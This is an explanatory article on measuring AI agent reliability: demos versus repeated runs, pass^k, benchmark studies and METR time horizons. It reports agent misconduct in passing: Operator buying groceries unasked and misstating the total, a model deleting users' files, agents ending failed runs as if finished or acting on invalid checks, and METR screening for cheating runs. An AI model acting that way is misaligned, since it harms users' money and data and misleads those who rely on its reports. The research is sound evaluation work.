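# Can AI agents be shown to work reliably on long, messy everyday tasks?

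## What a demonstration shows, and what dependable use requires

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that carries out a task by taking actions and reacting to the results. A chatbot can explain how to book a flight, while an agent opens the travel site, picks the flight, types in the passenger's name and, if its user allows it, pays. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), which announced one of the company's first agents, summarizes the idea: "you give it a task and it will execute it".

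Such agents are now a consumer product. Meta launched one, Muse, in September 2026, and Americans downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta’s viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you* (2026). Companies offer them for whole errands. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) lists booking travel, filling out forms and chasing refunds, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) lists hunting for flats and cheaper internet deals. It is fairly easy to show that an agent can do such an errand but much harder to show that people can depend on it to do so, and the two claims need different evidence.

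A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, the harness, turns that text into clicks, keystrokes or commands and feeds the results back. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model inside Operator, which starts each turn with a screenshot. The model reasons about what to do next, then clicks, scrolls or types, and repeats the cycle until it judges the task finished or needs the user. Small errands take many turns. Sherwood News reported that in two of OpenAI's published recordings, an online grammar quiz took 152 steps and finding the amount of a refund took 146.

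A run is one attempt at a task, from request to finish. Two runs of the same request can go differently because the agent plans as it goes. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the July 2025 announcement of Operator's successor, acknowledges that the agent can take different routes through the same task on different runs.

Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The grader that applies the rule may be a person, another language model, or a program that checks, for example, whether the right file exists. The result is usually a single percentage, which depends as much on the tasks as on the agent. In January 2025, the model behind OpenAI's Operator scored 87% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, 58.1% on WebArena, which uses imitation sites, and 38.1% on OSWorld, which covers whole desktop computers. People scored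 78.2% on WebArena and 72.4% on OSWorld. OpenAI said that most WebVoyager tasks are relatively simple. The model's scores are now out of date, but at the time any of the three would have been an honest answer to how often it worked.

### Booking a flight, on stage and at home

In a scripted demonstration of an AI agent, the presenters choose the task, the site and the wording in advance. For example, a presenter might ask an agent, in front of an audience, to book one economy seat from London to Lisbon, leaving on 9 June and returning on 16 June. The agent already has the travel site open, the passenger's details are in the account and the card is on file. The agent searches, selects a flight and stops at the payment page, where the presenter approves the purchase. If the page hangs, the presenter starts again.

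On 12 November 2026, the travel technology company Travelport, Mastercard and two smaller firms announced a demonstration in which an agent searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) reported that the user approved the exact booking and price, the agent never saw the card number, and the payment system would have stopped any charge that differed from the approval. The transaction was a trial for a service not yet open to the public, and the companies named neither the airline nor the price. The trial is decent evidence that the connections between agent, airline and bank work, but one successful booking is very little evidence that the next hundred would succeed.

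A parent might give an agent the same errand by typing, "Get us to Lisbon around half-term, not too expensive, and no dawn flights." This example is invented but ordinary.

| What happens | What the agent has to do | What this tests |
|---|---|---|
| The dates are vague | Find out when the school holiday falls and which days suit, or ask | Handling unclear instructions |
| The fare rises by £60 at checkout | Notice the new price and go back to the user before paying | Reacting to a change partway through |
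| The cheapest fare excludes cabin bags | Read the rule, add the bag fee and compare the flights again | Finding a condition that changes the answer |
| The account has "Kate", the passport "Katherine" | Spot the mismatch before the airline issues a ticket | Resolving conflicting information |
| The bank sends a code to the user's phone | Hand over, wait, then resume without booking twice | Recovering from an interruption |
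| The airline cancels the return flight a week later | Find the booking, work out the options and rebook or claim a refund | Keeping hold of a task over days, with money at stake |

The agent met none of these problems on stage, but at home it may meet several at once, and they can interact. For example, the bag fee can make another flight the cheapest, which may change the dates, and the parent then has to approve the new ones. This makes the errand a long-horizon task, meaning one with many steps that depend on each other. It is also messy, because the instructions are unclear, the information conflicts, conditions change and mistakes cost money.

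A business may also forbid agents to do the task. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that in November 2026 United barred outside AI agents from booking its flights, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules. The ban applies even when a person supervises the agent or approves its actions, according to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*. Southwest, by contrast, opened its flight listings to ChatGPT users. An agent that books flawlessly on one airline's site may therefore have no permitted way to book on another's, and the best it can do there is tell its user.

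### What one success leaves open

A successful run proves that the task is possible, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted before the first such run. It doesn't show that an agent can do the task reliably. *GPT-5*, a sceptical 2025 essay from Second Thoughts, granted that agents could already go online and book a flight, "though not yet very reliably".

The most obvious thing missing from a demonstration is the success rate. An agent that succeeds in its only attempt might work nineteen times in twenty or one time in three. When OpenAI launched Operator, it published a small table of prompts that it had tried ten times each. Operator correctly entered a shopping list into the to-do app Todoist in all 10 attempts. It succeeded in 3 out of 10 when asked to search the property site Redfin for an energy-efficient Seattle townhouse within a given budget and size.

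A success also doesn't establish the range of conditions under which the agent works. The same table reports Operator's results on two versions of one task, finding a London concert hall for 150 people on the venue site Tagvenue, for a full day, under £90 an hour, with parking and wheelchair access. Operator succeeded 8 times in 10 when the prompt gave the hours as "9 am to 12 am" and suggested checking the filters section, but 3 times in 10 when the prompt gave only the starting hour and left out the hint. With only ten attempts at each, luck may account for part of the gap, but OpenAI presented the pair as an example of a known weakness: for some tasks the success rate was high only when the prompt explained how to use the website. This matters in everyday use because people who delegate an errand seldom know which hint the agent needs.

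A success rate also doesn't show how serious the failures are, because it counts each one equally. Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts resembling everyday use, such as purchases and email. The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the product, lists 13 errors. Users could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

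Rare failures can be worse still, and a success rate hardly reflects them. In 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in what the company described as a handful of cases, when people ran it with full access to their computers. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* traces the deletions to a failed attempt to redirect a temporary folder, which wiped the user's entire home directory. A handful of cases across a large user base would barely lower the average success rate, however much each user lost.

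### Choosing what to show

Presenters pick tasks that they expect the agent to complete. This isn't dishonest, but it means the audience is likely to see the agent succeed more often than it would in everyday use.

At the Operator launch on 23 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and three colleagues had the agent make a dinner reservation, buy tickets and order groceries. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) observed that all of these were already easy to do without an agent. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that Operator still had difficulty with slideshows and calendars, neither of which appears in Axios' account of the demonstration.

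A demonstration on a popular site is also weak evidence that an agent will work on a less familiar one, such as a local dentist's. The groceries came from Instacart, which OpenAI listed as a collaborator on the product. OpenAI reported that the model struggled with interfaces it had rarely encountered in training, and that it succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts on an unfamiliar web page editor.

Finally there is the choice of take. Suppose that an agent succeeds at a task 30% of the time and that attempts are independent. The chance that five takes all fail is 0.7 multiplied by itself five times, about 0.17. So a presenter with time for five takes has an 83% chance of at least one good recording of a task that usually fails. (The sum is general, and no claim about how OpenAI made its recordings.)

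These effects add up. OpenAI deserves some credit for printing its poor results next to the good ones, but even that table cannot establish an overall success rate. Operator succeeded in 57 of the 80 attempts listed, or 71%, but OpenAI selected the prompts to illustrate strengths and weaknesses, and a different selection would have given a different rate.

### Operator and the dozen eggs

At launch, OpenAI wrote that Operator should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order, and that it would hand the browser to the user for logins and payment details. About two weeks later, on 7 February according to the AI Incident Database, Operator bought something nobody had asked it to buy.

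In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged it in to grocery delivery services, which gave it access to his saved cards. Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. It then moved to Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he got a phone alert about a purchase. Operator had bought eggs for $13.19 and added a tip and charges for priority, delivery, service and a bag, bringing the total to $31.43. OpenAI replied that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

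This was a grocery order on Instacart, the kind of errand OpenAI had shown on stage. But this time the request was to find items without buying them, a payment card was saved, and nobody was watching.

Such a failure is consistent with OpenAI's own testing. On a set of 607 tasks with risky actions, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it, so it went ahead without asking in roughly one case in twelve. Asking for confirmation might not have fully protected Fowler either. Operator reported the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees, so he would have been approving the wrong price. The check in the Travelport transaction addresses this kind of error by making the payment fail unless it matches what the user approved.

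One bad purchase is also an anecdote. It proves that the failure is possible, just as a demonstration proves that success is possible, but neither shows how often the outcome occurs. Fowler's other results with Operator that week were mixed, and a selection of them could make a persuasive advertisement or a persuasive warning. Operator booked a restaurant, made a meme and changed a Facebook privacy setting. It got a calendar date wrong, and failed at web research and at negotiating with a customer service agent. On his internet bill, it misread a saving of $13 a month as a price of $13 a month. When he asked for the full cost, it corrected itself and pointed out that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

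OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025, and the product is history.

### Will more capable agents simply be more reliable?

One view is that agents will become reliable as they become more capable. Many failures are plain mistakes, such as the missed minus sign on Fowler's bill, and a model that reads screens better will make fewer of them. If errors become rare enough, it may no longer matter much whether the remaining ones are predictable. If this view is right, the failures of early 2025 are weak evidence of how agents will perform two years later, and better models will make most separate work on reliability unnecessary.

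The other view treats reliability as a separate property that people have to measure and build. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for it by analogy with aviation and nuclear power, where engineers long ago stopped treating average performance as a measure of safety. They distinguish reliability, which concerns the nature of an agent's failures, from accuracy, which concerns how often it fails. They ask whether an agent gets the same result each time it does the same task, copes with imperfect conditions, and signals when it is unsure, and whether its mistakes are fixable. An agent's average performance could improve without any of these improving. In their tests, nearly two years of rapid capability gains brought only modest gains in reliability, a result they call tentative.

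They also raise two serious objections to their own argument. The first is that reliability may still be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy, since a straight line through their data would reach full reliability in three years. They doubt that progress will follow a straight line, because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%, and so on. The second is that people may be able to live with an agent that is right 99% of the time, however unpredictable the remaining 1%. They reply that agents working alone where the stakes are high need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, and they do not think language-model agents are on track to reach it.

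Operator's record fits either view. OpenAI reported that the later model asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases that needed it, up from 92%, and in every financial transaction in the test set. The improvement could come from a better model making fewer mistakes. But after the egg incident, OpenAI had also said it was tightening the confirmation requirements for transactions, which is the kind of targeted repair that the second view recommends.

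How much the disagreement matters depends on the errand. An agent that handles one errand a day and gets 99% of them right will fail three or four times a year. Hardly anyone will mind if the failures are odd songs in a playlist, but a family whose plane tickets are booked in the wrong name will probably go back to booking its own flights.

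## Repeating the same task: from one success to consistent success

A household that has an agent reorder its groceries every Friday needs the order to be right each time. One way to test this is to give the agent the same task repeatedly and count the successes. Different ways of turning those counts into a score can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, the share of single runs that succeed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its runs are independent, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Researchers average these values over all the tasks in a benchmark. Both equal pass@1 when k = 1, and as k grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall.

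The presenter's 83% chance of at least one good recording in five takes was a pass@5. The same agent's pass^5 is only 0.2%.

### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A always passes 80 of them and never passes the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of passing each task on any attempt.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 80% | almost 100% |
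| pass^8 | 80% | 16.8% |

Agent B's pass^8 is 0.8^8, or about 0.17. The two agents would look equal on a benchmark that runs each task once. But for someone who repeats one errand every week, Agent A would either succeed every week or never, while Agent B would fail about once every five weeks, whatever the errand is.

Pass@k makes most sense when attempts take little time or effort and a program can check them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to score Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote short Python functions. Automatic tests checked each function, so a programmer could reasonably have the model write a hundred versions and keep one that passed. Pass@k is less suitable for a task like booking a flight, because each failed attempt could leave the user with a wrong booking.

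### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows an agent's true success rate on a task, so researchers run the task n times, count c successes and estimate pass^k as

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs that contain only successes. Researchers calculate it for each task and average the results. The matching formula for pass@k, which Chen and colleagues set out, is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), or one minus the share of groups that contain only failures. Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that if someone repeated the whole experiment many times, the estimates would average out to the true value.

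An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one experiment. Suppose an agent passes a task in 8 of 10 runs, and we use those runs to estimate its pass^8. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, and only one contains only successes, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. But if the agent's true success rate is 0.8, its true pass^8 is 16.8%.

Here is everything that ten runs by such an agent could show:

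| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% |

Weighted by how often they happen, the estimates average 16.8%, the correct value. But one extra success, nine instead of eight, multiplies the estimate by nine. The estimate is this sensitive because k is nearly as large as n, so the possible groups of eight overlap almost completely and ten runs contain very little information about long unbroken streaks. More runs of each task would help. Averaging over hundreds of tasks also helps, because the errors on individual tasks partly cancel.

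Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates, on average, the chance that all k attempts succeed. In the example it gives the right answer, 0.8^8 or about 17%, only because the agent happened to succeed at its true rate. Over many batches of ten runs, the estimate would average about 29%, because lucky batches raise it more than unlucky ones lower it.

### Where pass^k came from

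*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure how reliably customer service agents behave. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a second language model plays the customer. The agent talks to the customer, uses software tools to look up information and change records, and has to follow a written company policy. At the end, a program checks whether the company's database matches the state that correct handling would have produced.

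In the first τ-bench results, which are now dated, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of single retail runs and 35% of single airline runs, and its pass^8 in retail was about 25%. Sierra, the company where the benchmark originated, later said such results showed a weakness that testing each task once would have missed. Some of τ-bench's answer keys turned out to be faulty, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off.

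Even so, the retail figures suggest that GPT-4o was much more reliable on some tasks than on others. If it had been like Agent B, with a 61% chance of success on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, much lower than it was.

### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

Tests of newer models show the same pattern in more detail. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a benchmark built at Microsoft with 507 office and customer service tasks. The tasks are set in five invented businesses and include refunding part of an order, changing a hotel booking, filing a car insurance claim and giving an employee access to an application.

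Each run starts with a fixed request, which often leaves out something the agent needs. A language model playing the user is given the missing facts and instructed to reveal them only when the agent asks. The agent also gets a company policy, between about 900 and 3,700 words long, and a set of tools for reading and changing records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. A wrong value, a missing change or an extra change counts as failure. Thirty of the tasks also set a condition on the agent's final message. The researchers restore the database after each run. They ran each task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model.

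| Model | pass@1 | pass^20, as published | pass@20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | In some runs | In none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 93.9% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Astra, from OpenAI, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are less than one point apart on pass@1, but Astra passed more than three times as many tasks in all 20 runs. Kimi K3 beats both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on pass@20, with only 31 tasks that it never passed. Opus 5 has the best pass@1 and pass^20, though its lead over Astra on pass^20 is well within the margin of error.

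The published pass^20 scores are not quite comparable across models. Li and colleagues say they raised the observed success rate to the 20th power, because the unbiased estimator gives zero for any task not passed in all 20 runs and so can't separate models on hard tasks. Their shortcut gives a task passed 19 times out of 20 a score of 36%. But the published figure for Claude Opus 5 is exactly 241 divided by 507, which is the share of tasks it passed in all 20 runs. By that stricter measure, the three models score 47.5%, 45.6% and 13.4%. The ranking stays the same, but Kimi K3 looks even less consistent.

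Some of the variation between runs also comes from the simulated user, which phrases things differently each time and occasionally makes something up. An automated audit flagged 6.3% of its replies as containing an unsupported claim or a contradiction, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged replies they checked. In most other respects, the simulated user is easier to work with than a real one because it is cooperative, never misremembers and never changes its mind. Li and colleagues don't claim that the tasks are a representative sample of office work. They ran the models at medium reasoning effort and capped the length of each response, so the models might do better with other settings.

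### When failures gather on particular tasks

Astra's pass^20 is surprisingly close to its pass@1 of 58.3%. It passed 231 of 507 tasks (45.6%) on all 20 runs. If it had a 58.3% chance on every task, it would pass a given task 20 times in a row only about once in 50,000 tries. Astra resembles Agent A in that its success depends far more on the task than on chance variation between runs.

The 147 tasks that Astra never passed account for about 70% of its failed runs. Kimi K3 failed almost exactly as often overall, but only 14% of its failed runs were on tasks it never passed, and the rest were spread across tasks it passed at least once.

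Because of these differences, a single successful run can be decent evidence of consistency for one agent and very poor evidence for another. If one of Astra's successful runs is picked at random, there is a 78% chance that it comes from a task Astra passed all 20 times. For Kimi K3, the chance is 23%. People watching a single successful demonstration can't tell which case they are seeing without the results of repeated runs.

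Failures are generally easier to manage when they are concentrated in particular tasks. A company can run each kind of request 20 times before launch, let the agent handle the kinds it always passes, and send the rest to staff. Engineers can reproduce a failure that happens every time, which makes it much easier to fix. With an agent like Kimi K3, almost any task might fail on a given run, so testing can't identify which requests to send to staff, and the company would need to check nearly everything the agent does.

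Sorting requests in advance only works if someone can tell which group a new request belongs to, and the type of business is a poor guide. Astra's pass@1 ranged from 46.6% in car insurance to 71.7% in retail, so it failed more than a quarter of the time even in its best category. Li and colleagues attributed 97% of its failures to tool errors, unmet conditions and failed searches that it didn't recover from, but these causes are too broad to predict which requests will fail.

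The other catch is that a customer whose request is among the 147 tasks Astra never passed would be better off if failures were random, because asking again might then work. Another model with the same tools, Kimi K3, passed all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once, so it passed at least 116 of the 147.

### Why the same task goes differently

Agents that operate a whole computer are also inconsistent. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks (pass@10) and all ten times on about 36% (pass^10). On roughly 42% of the tasks, then, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

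The researchers tested three possible causes: randomness, ambiguous instructions and varying plans. They changed one thing at a time and compared success over three runs.

A language model normally chooses each next word partly at random, which may be why an agent's results vary between runs. The researchers switched this randomness off in three smaller models. Pass^3 rose by about five points for OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5, to 18.0% and 20.5%, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a model from the Qwen family. All three still passed some tasks in one run and failed them in another, presumably because the computer itself doesn't behave identically each time. Also fixing the agent's overall plan in advance had mixed effects. It brought the Qwen model back up to 21.9%, but lowered UI-TARS-1.5 to 16.9% and barely changed OpenCUA. In a separate test with larger models, cosmetic changes to the desktop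 between runs lowered the pass^3 of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61.2% to 55.7%. Removing the randomness inside the model therefore isn't enough to make an agent consistent, and it makes some models do worse.

Ambiguous instructions had a larger effect. In a hypothetical example, a user might ask an agent to save a report as a PDF without saying where, while the grader looks in one particular folder. An agent that may choose a different folder on each run will pass some runs and fail others. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the grader would check, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose by six points and an older Kimi model's by between two and three.

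This is good evidence that unclear requests cause inconsistency, but it probably overstates what clearer requests would achieve in practice. The researchers worked from the grading program, which ordinary users don't have. Part of the gain may come from telling the agent about the grader's quirks rather than what a user would want.

Even with clear instructions, an agent may choose a different plan each time, and some plans fail more easily than others. To test this, the researchers took records of earlier runs, had a language model identify what had worked and what had failed, and gave the agent the resulting plan. After two rounds, pass^3 had risen from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for the Kimi model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got worse after the first round and nearly recovered after the second. The researchers suspect this happened because it tends to solve tasks by writing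 code, whose effects were hard to see in the records.

Clearer instructions and better plans together raised GPT-5's score by almost 20 points, but the model still failed at least one run in three on about a third of the tasks. Both improvements relied on knowing how the grader judged the task.

### Retrying needs someone who can recognise a failure

The gap between pass@1 and pass@k is how much retrying could raise an agent's success rate if its user noticed every failure. Agent B fails one run in five, so one retry after each failure would raise its success rate from 80% to 96%. Agent A would gain nothing, because it fails the same tasks every time.

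Extra attempts help much less when there is no reliable way to tell which one succeeded. Chen and colleagues described pass@k as the result of letting an oracle, which already knows the tests, pick the best of k attempts. They found that a version of Codex solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with a single attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose an attempt, and 44.5% when they instead chose the attempt in which the model had given its own words the highest average probability.

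Everyday tasks seldom come with tests, and failed runs often look successful. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models on Thinkingbox. In 85% of them, the agent had ended the conversation normally, as though it had finished. In 67%, it had also used a tool that changes records and received no obvious error from its last tool call.

If Agent B's user notices only a third of its failures, one retry raises its success rate from 80% to about 85%, rather than the 96% it would reach if the user noticed them all. The user can catch more failures by opening the booking or looking at the bank statement, but checking uses some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

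Another problem with retrying outside a laboratory is that changes made by the failed attempt remain. Thinkingbox restores the database before each run, but in 43% of the failed runs the agent had left behind a change it shouldn't have made, such as a duplicate record. In real life, a second attempt at a refund or a flight booking may therefore end with two refunds or two tickets.

When someone can recognise a failure, explaining what went wrong helps the agent more than just letting it try again. The OSWorld experiments allowed up to five retries after a failed run. GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 64.5% when the agent was told only that it had failed, and to 73.0% when a simulated user also explained what was wrong. Stating the requirements clearly at the start, with no retries, gave 68.1%, so clear instructions helped GPT-5 more than retries without an explanation. But the Kimi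 model did better with such retries (62.3%) than with clear instructions (55.5%).

Agents don't necessarily stop or start again when they detect a problem in their own work. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 97 tasks, mostly based on factory quality control, in which a check determines whether the next step makes sense. For example, if a measuring gauge is unreliable, there is no point in analysing its measurements. The researchers built matched tasks with the same workflow but different data, so that the check passed in some and failed in others. The agents correctly continued 92% of the time when the check passed, but correctly stopped or changed course only 19% of the time when it failed.

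In 174 of the wrong decisions, the agent had correctly reported the result of the check before running the analysis that the result ruled out. The scoring is strict, since it counts any forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves it out of its final report. But human experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that agents still acted on invalid evidence after 47% of the failed checks, with a range of 31% to 61%.

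Peng and colleagues also tried telling the agents that they were allowed to stop. This had little effect on most models, and 12 of the 13 still made the right decision after fewer than half of the failed checks. The top-scoring model improved from 23% to 79%, but the rate at which it continued when it should fell from 82% to 67%.

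## Longer tasks: how errors add up and when agents recover

Even booking a flight takes many clicks and decisions, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. In the simplest model, a task has n steps that must all succeed, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, regardless of what happened before. The agent then completes the task with probability p^n.

| Steps in the task | 99% right per step | 99.9% right per step |
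|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right would fail most hundred-step tasks. If it made a tenth as many errors, it could handle tasks ten times as long at about the same success rate.

Real tasks seldom meet these assumptions. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would get through all 152 steps of Operator's grammar quiz without an error only about one time in five. But many of Operator's steps were probably scrolls and clicks that it could have repeated without harm. How well p^n describes an agent depends on how often a wrong step ruins the attempt and how often the agent corrects its mistakes.

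### A half-life for agents

Counting steps is rather arbitrary, since filling in a passenger form could be one step or ten. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured a task's length by the time a person would need for it. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

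S(t) = 2^(−t/T50),

where T50 is the length at which it succeeds half the time, or its half-life. At twice that length it succeeds 25% of the time, and at three times 12.5%.

The same formula gives the longest task that an agent can do at any success rate q, which is T50 × ln(q) / ln(0.5). At 80% the length is 0.32 of the half-life, at 90% about one seventh and at 99% about one seventieth. Going from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten. An agent with a half-life of five hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about four minutes.

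Ord's model suggests why an agent that can do a day's work may not be able to do two days' work by doing one day after the other. In the model, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord took the model's decent fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that the agents of the time weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

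### How METR measures a time horizon

Ord used results from METR, a California non-profit that tests AI systems. METR reports an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method.

The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, and the longest took up to 30 hours. One 56-minute task was to work out from example files how data had changed format, and write a program to convert it.

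Next, they timed skilled professionals doing the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that is less affected by one very slow attempt. People failed nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks, and those attempts aren't counted. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

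The agents then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. (METR now runs each task six times, and its staff look for runs in which the agent cheated, because counting these as successes would lengthen the horizon.)

Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, meaning the task length at which the formula gives a success rate of one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the same curve crosses 80%, is h × 4^(−1/β).

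The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can work on its own. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of measurements, reports that agents usually take much less time than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, never passed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

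### Where the half-life model goes wrong

On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Given that 50% horizon, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. It also predicts 94% success on 27-minute tasks, compared with 80% on METR's curve.

The figures for any single agent are noisy, but the other agents' results differ from a constant failure rate in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. With a constant failure rate, it would be about three times shorter.

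In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which statisticians use to study how long machines or patients last. It adds one number, κ, to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ).

If κ is 1, this is the half-life model. If κ is below 1, the failure rate seems to fall as a task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model he tested. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a value of about 0.37. Ord wrote that he was persuaded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026.

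Here is what the two versions predict for an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours:

| Length of task for a person | Constant failure rate | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 93% | 84% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 6% | 20% |

The correction raises agents' estimated reliability on very long tasks but lowers it on short ones, which include most errands people would delegate. With κ at 0.6, the agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 15 seconds.

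Even that figure is very uncertain. METR's curve and the Weibull fit the data about equally well, yet Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is one twentieth as long. METR doesn't report 99% horizons. To measure one accurately, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that the horizon curve can't establish that agents recover, even when κ is below 1, because the same curve appears when some tasks are harder than others. Hamilton read a κ below 1 as a sign of recovery. On that reading, an agent that gets through the first part of a task has probably understood it and can deal with whatever comes next.

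Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks (the hard ones) and 20 hours on the other half. On average, it will pass 73% of one-hour tasks, 47% of four-hour tasks and 38% of eight-hour tasks. Its failure rate seems to drop from 27% in the first hour to about 5% an hour between the fourth and the eighth, although the rate never changes within a task. This happens because the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks by the fourth hour, so most of its remaining successes come from the easy ones, where it rarely fails.

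Repeated runs can help, because they show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If the differences are large, two runs of the same task will usually end the same way. Zhao reanalysed METR's data this way and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell during a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise. The newer data are less clear. Nine of ten leading models showed a rise in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks that people had actually been timed on.

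All of this rests on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that a long task behaves like a longer version of a short one. An apparent rise could mean that errors compound, or that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to test agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths.

### The latest horizons

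METR's estimates have grown quickly, and so has the uncertainty around them. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks that it passes to place the agent on the curve, and Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest tasks available. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks, few of which are that long.

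Estimated horizons below 16 hours also depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. When METR re-estimated the same models on a larger collection of tasks in January 2026, the estimated horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026).

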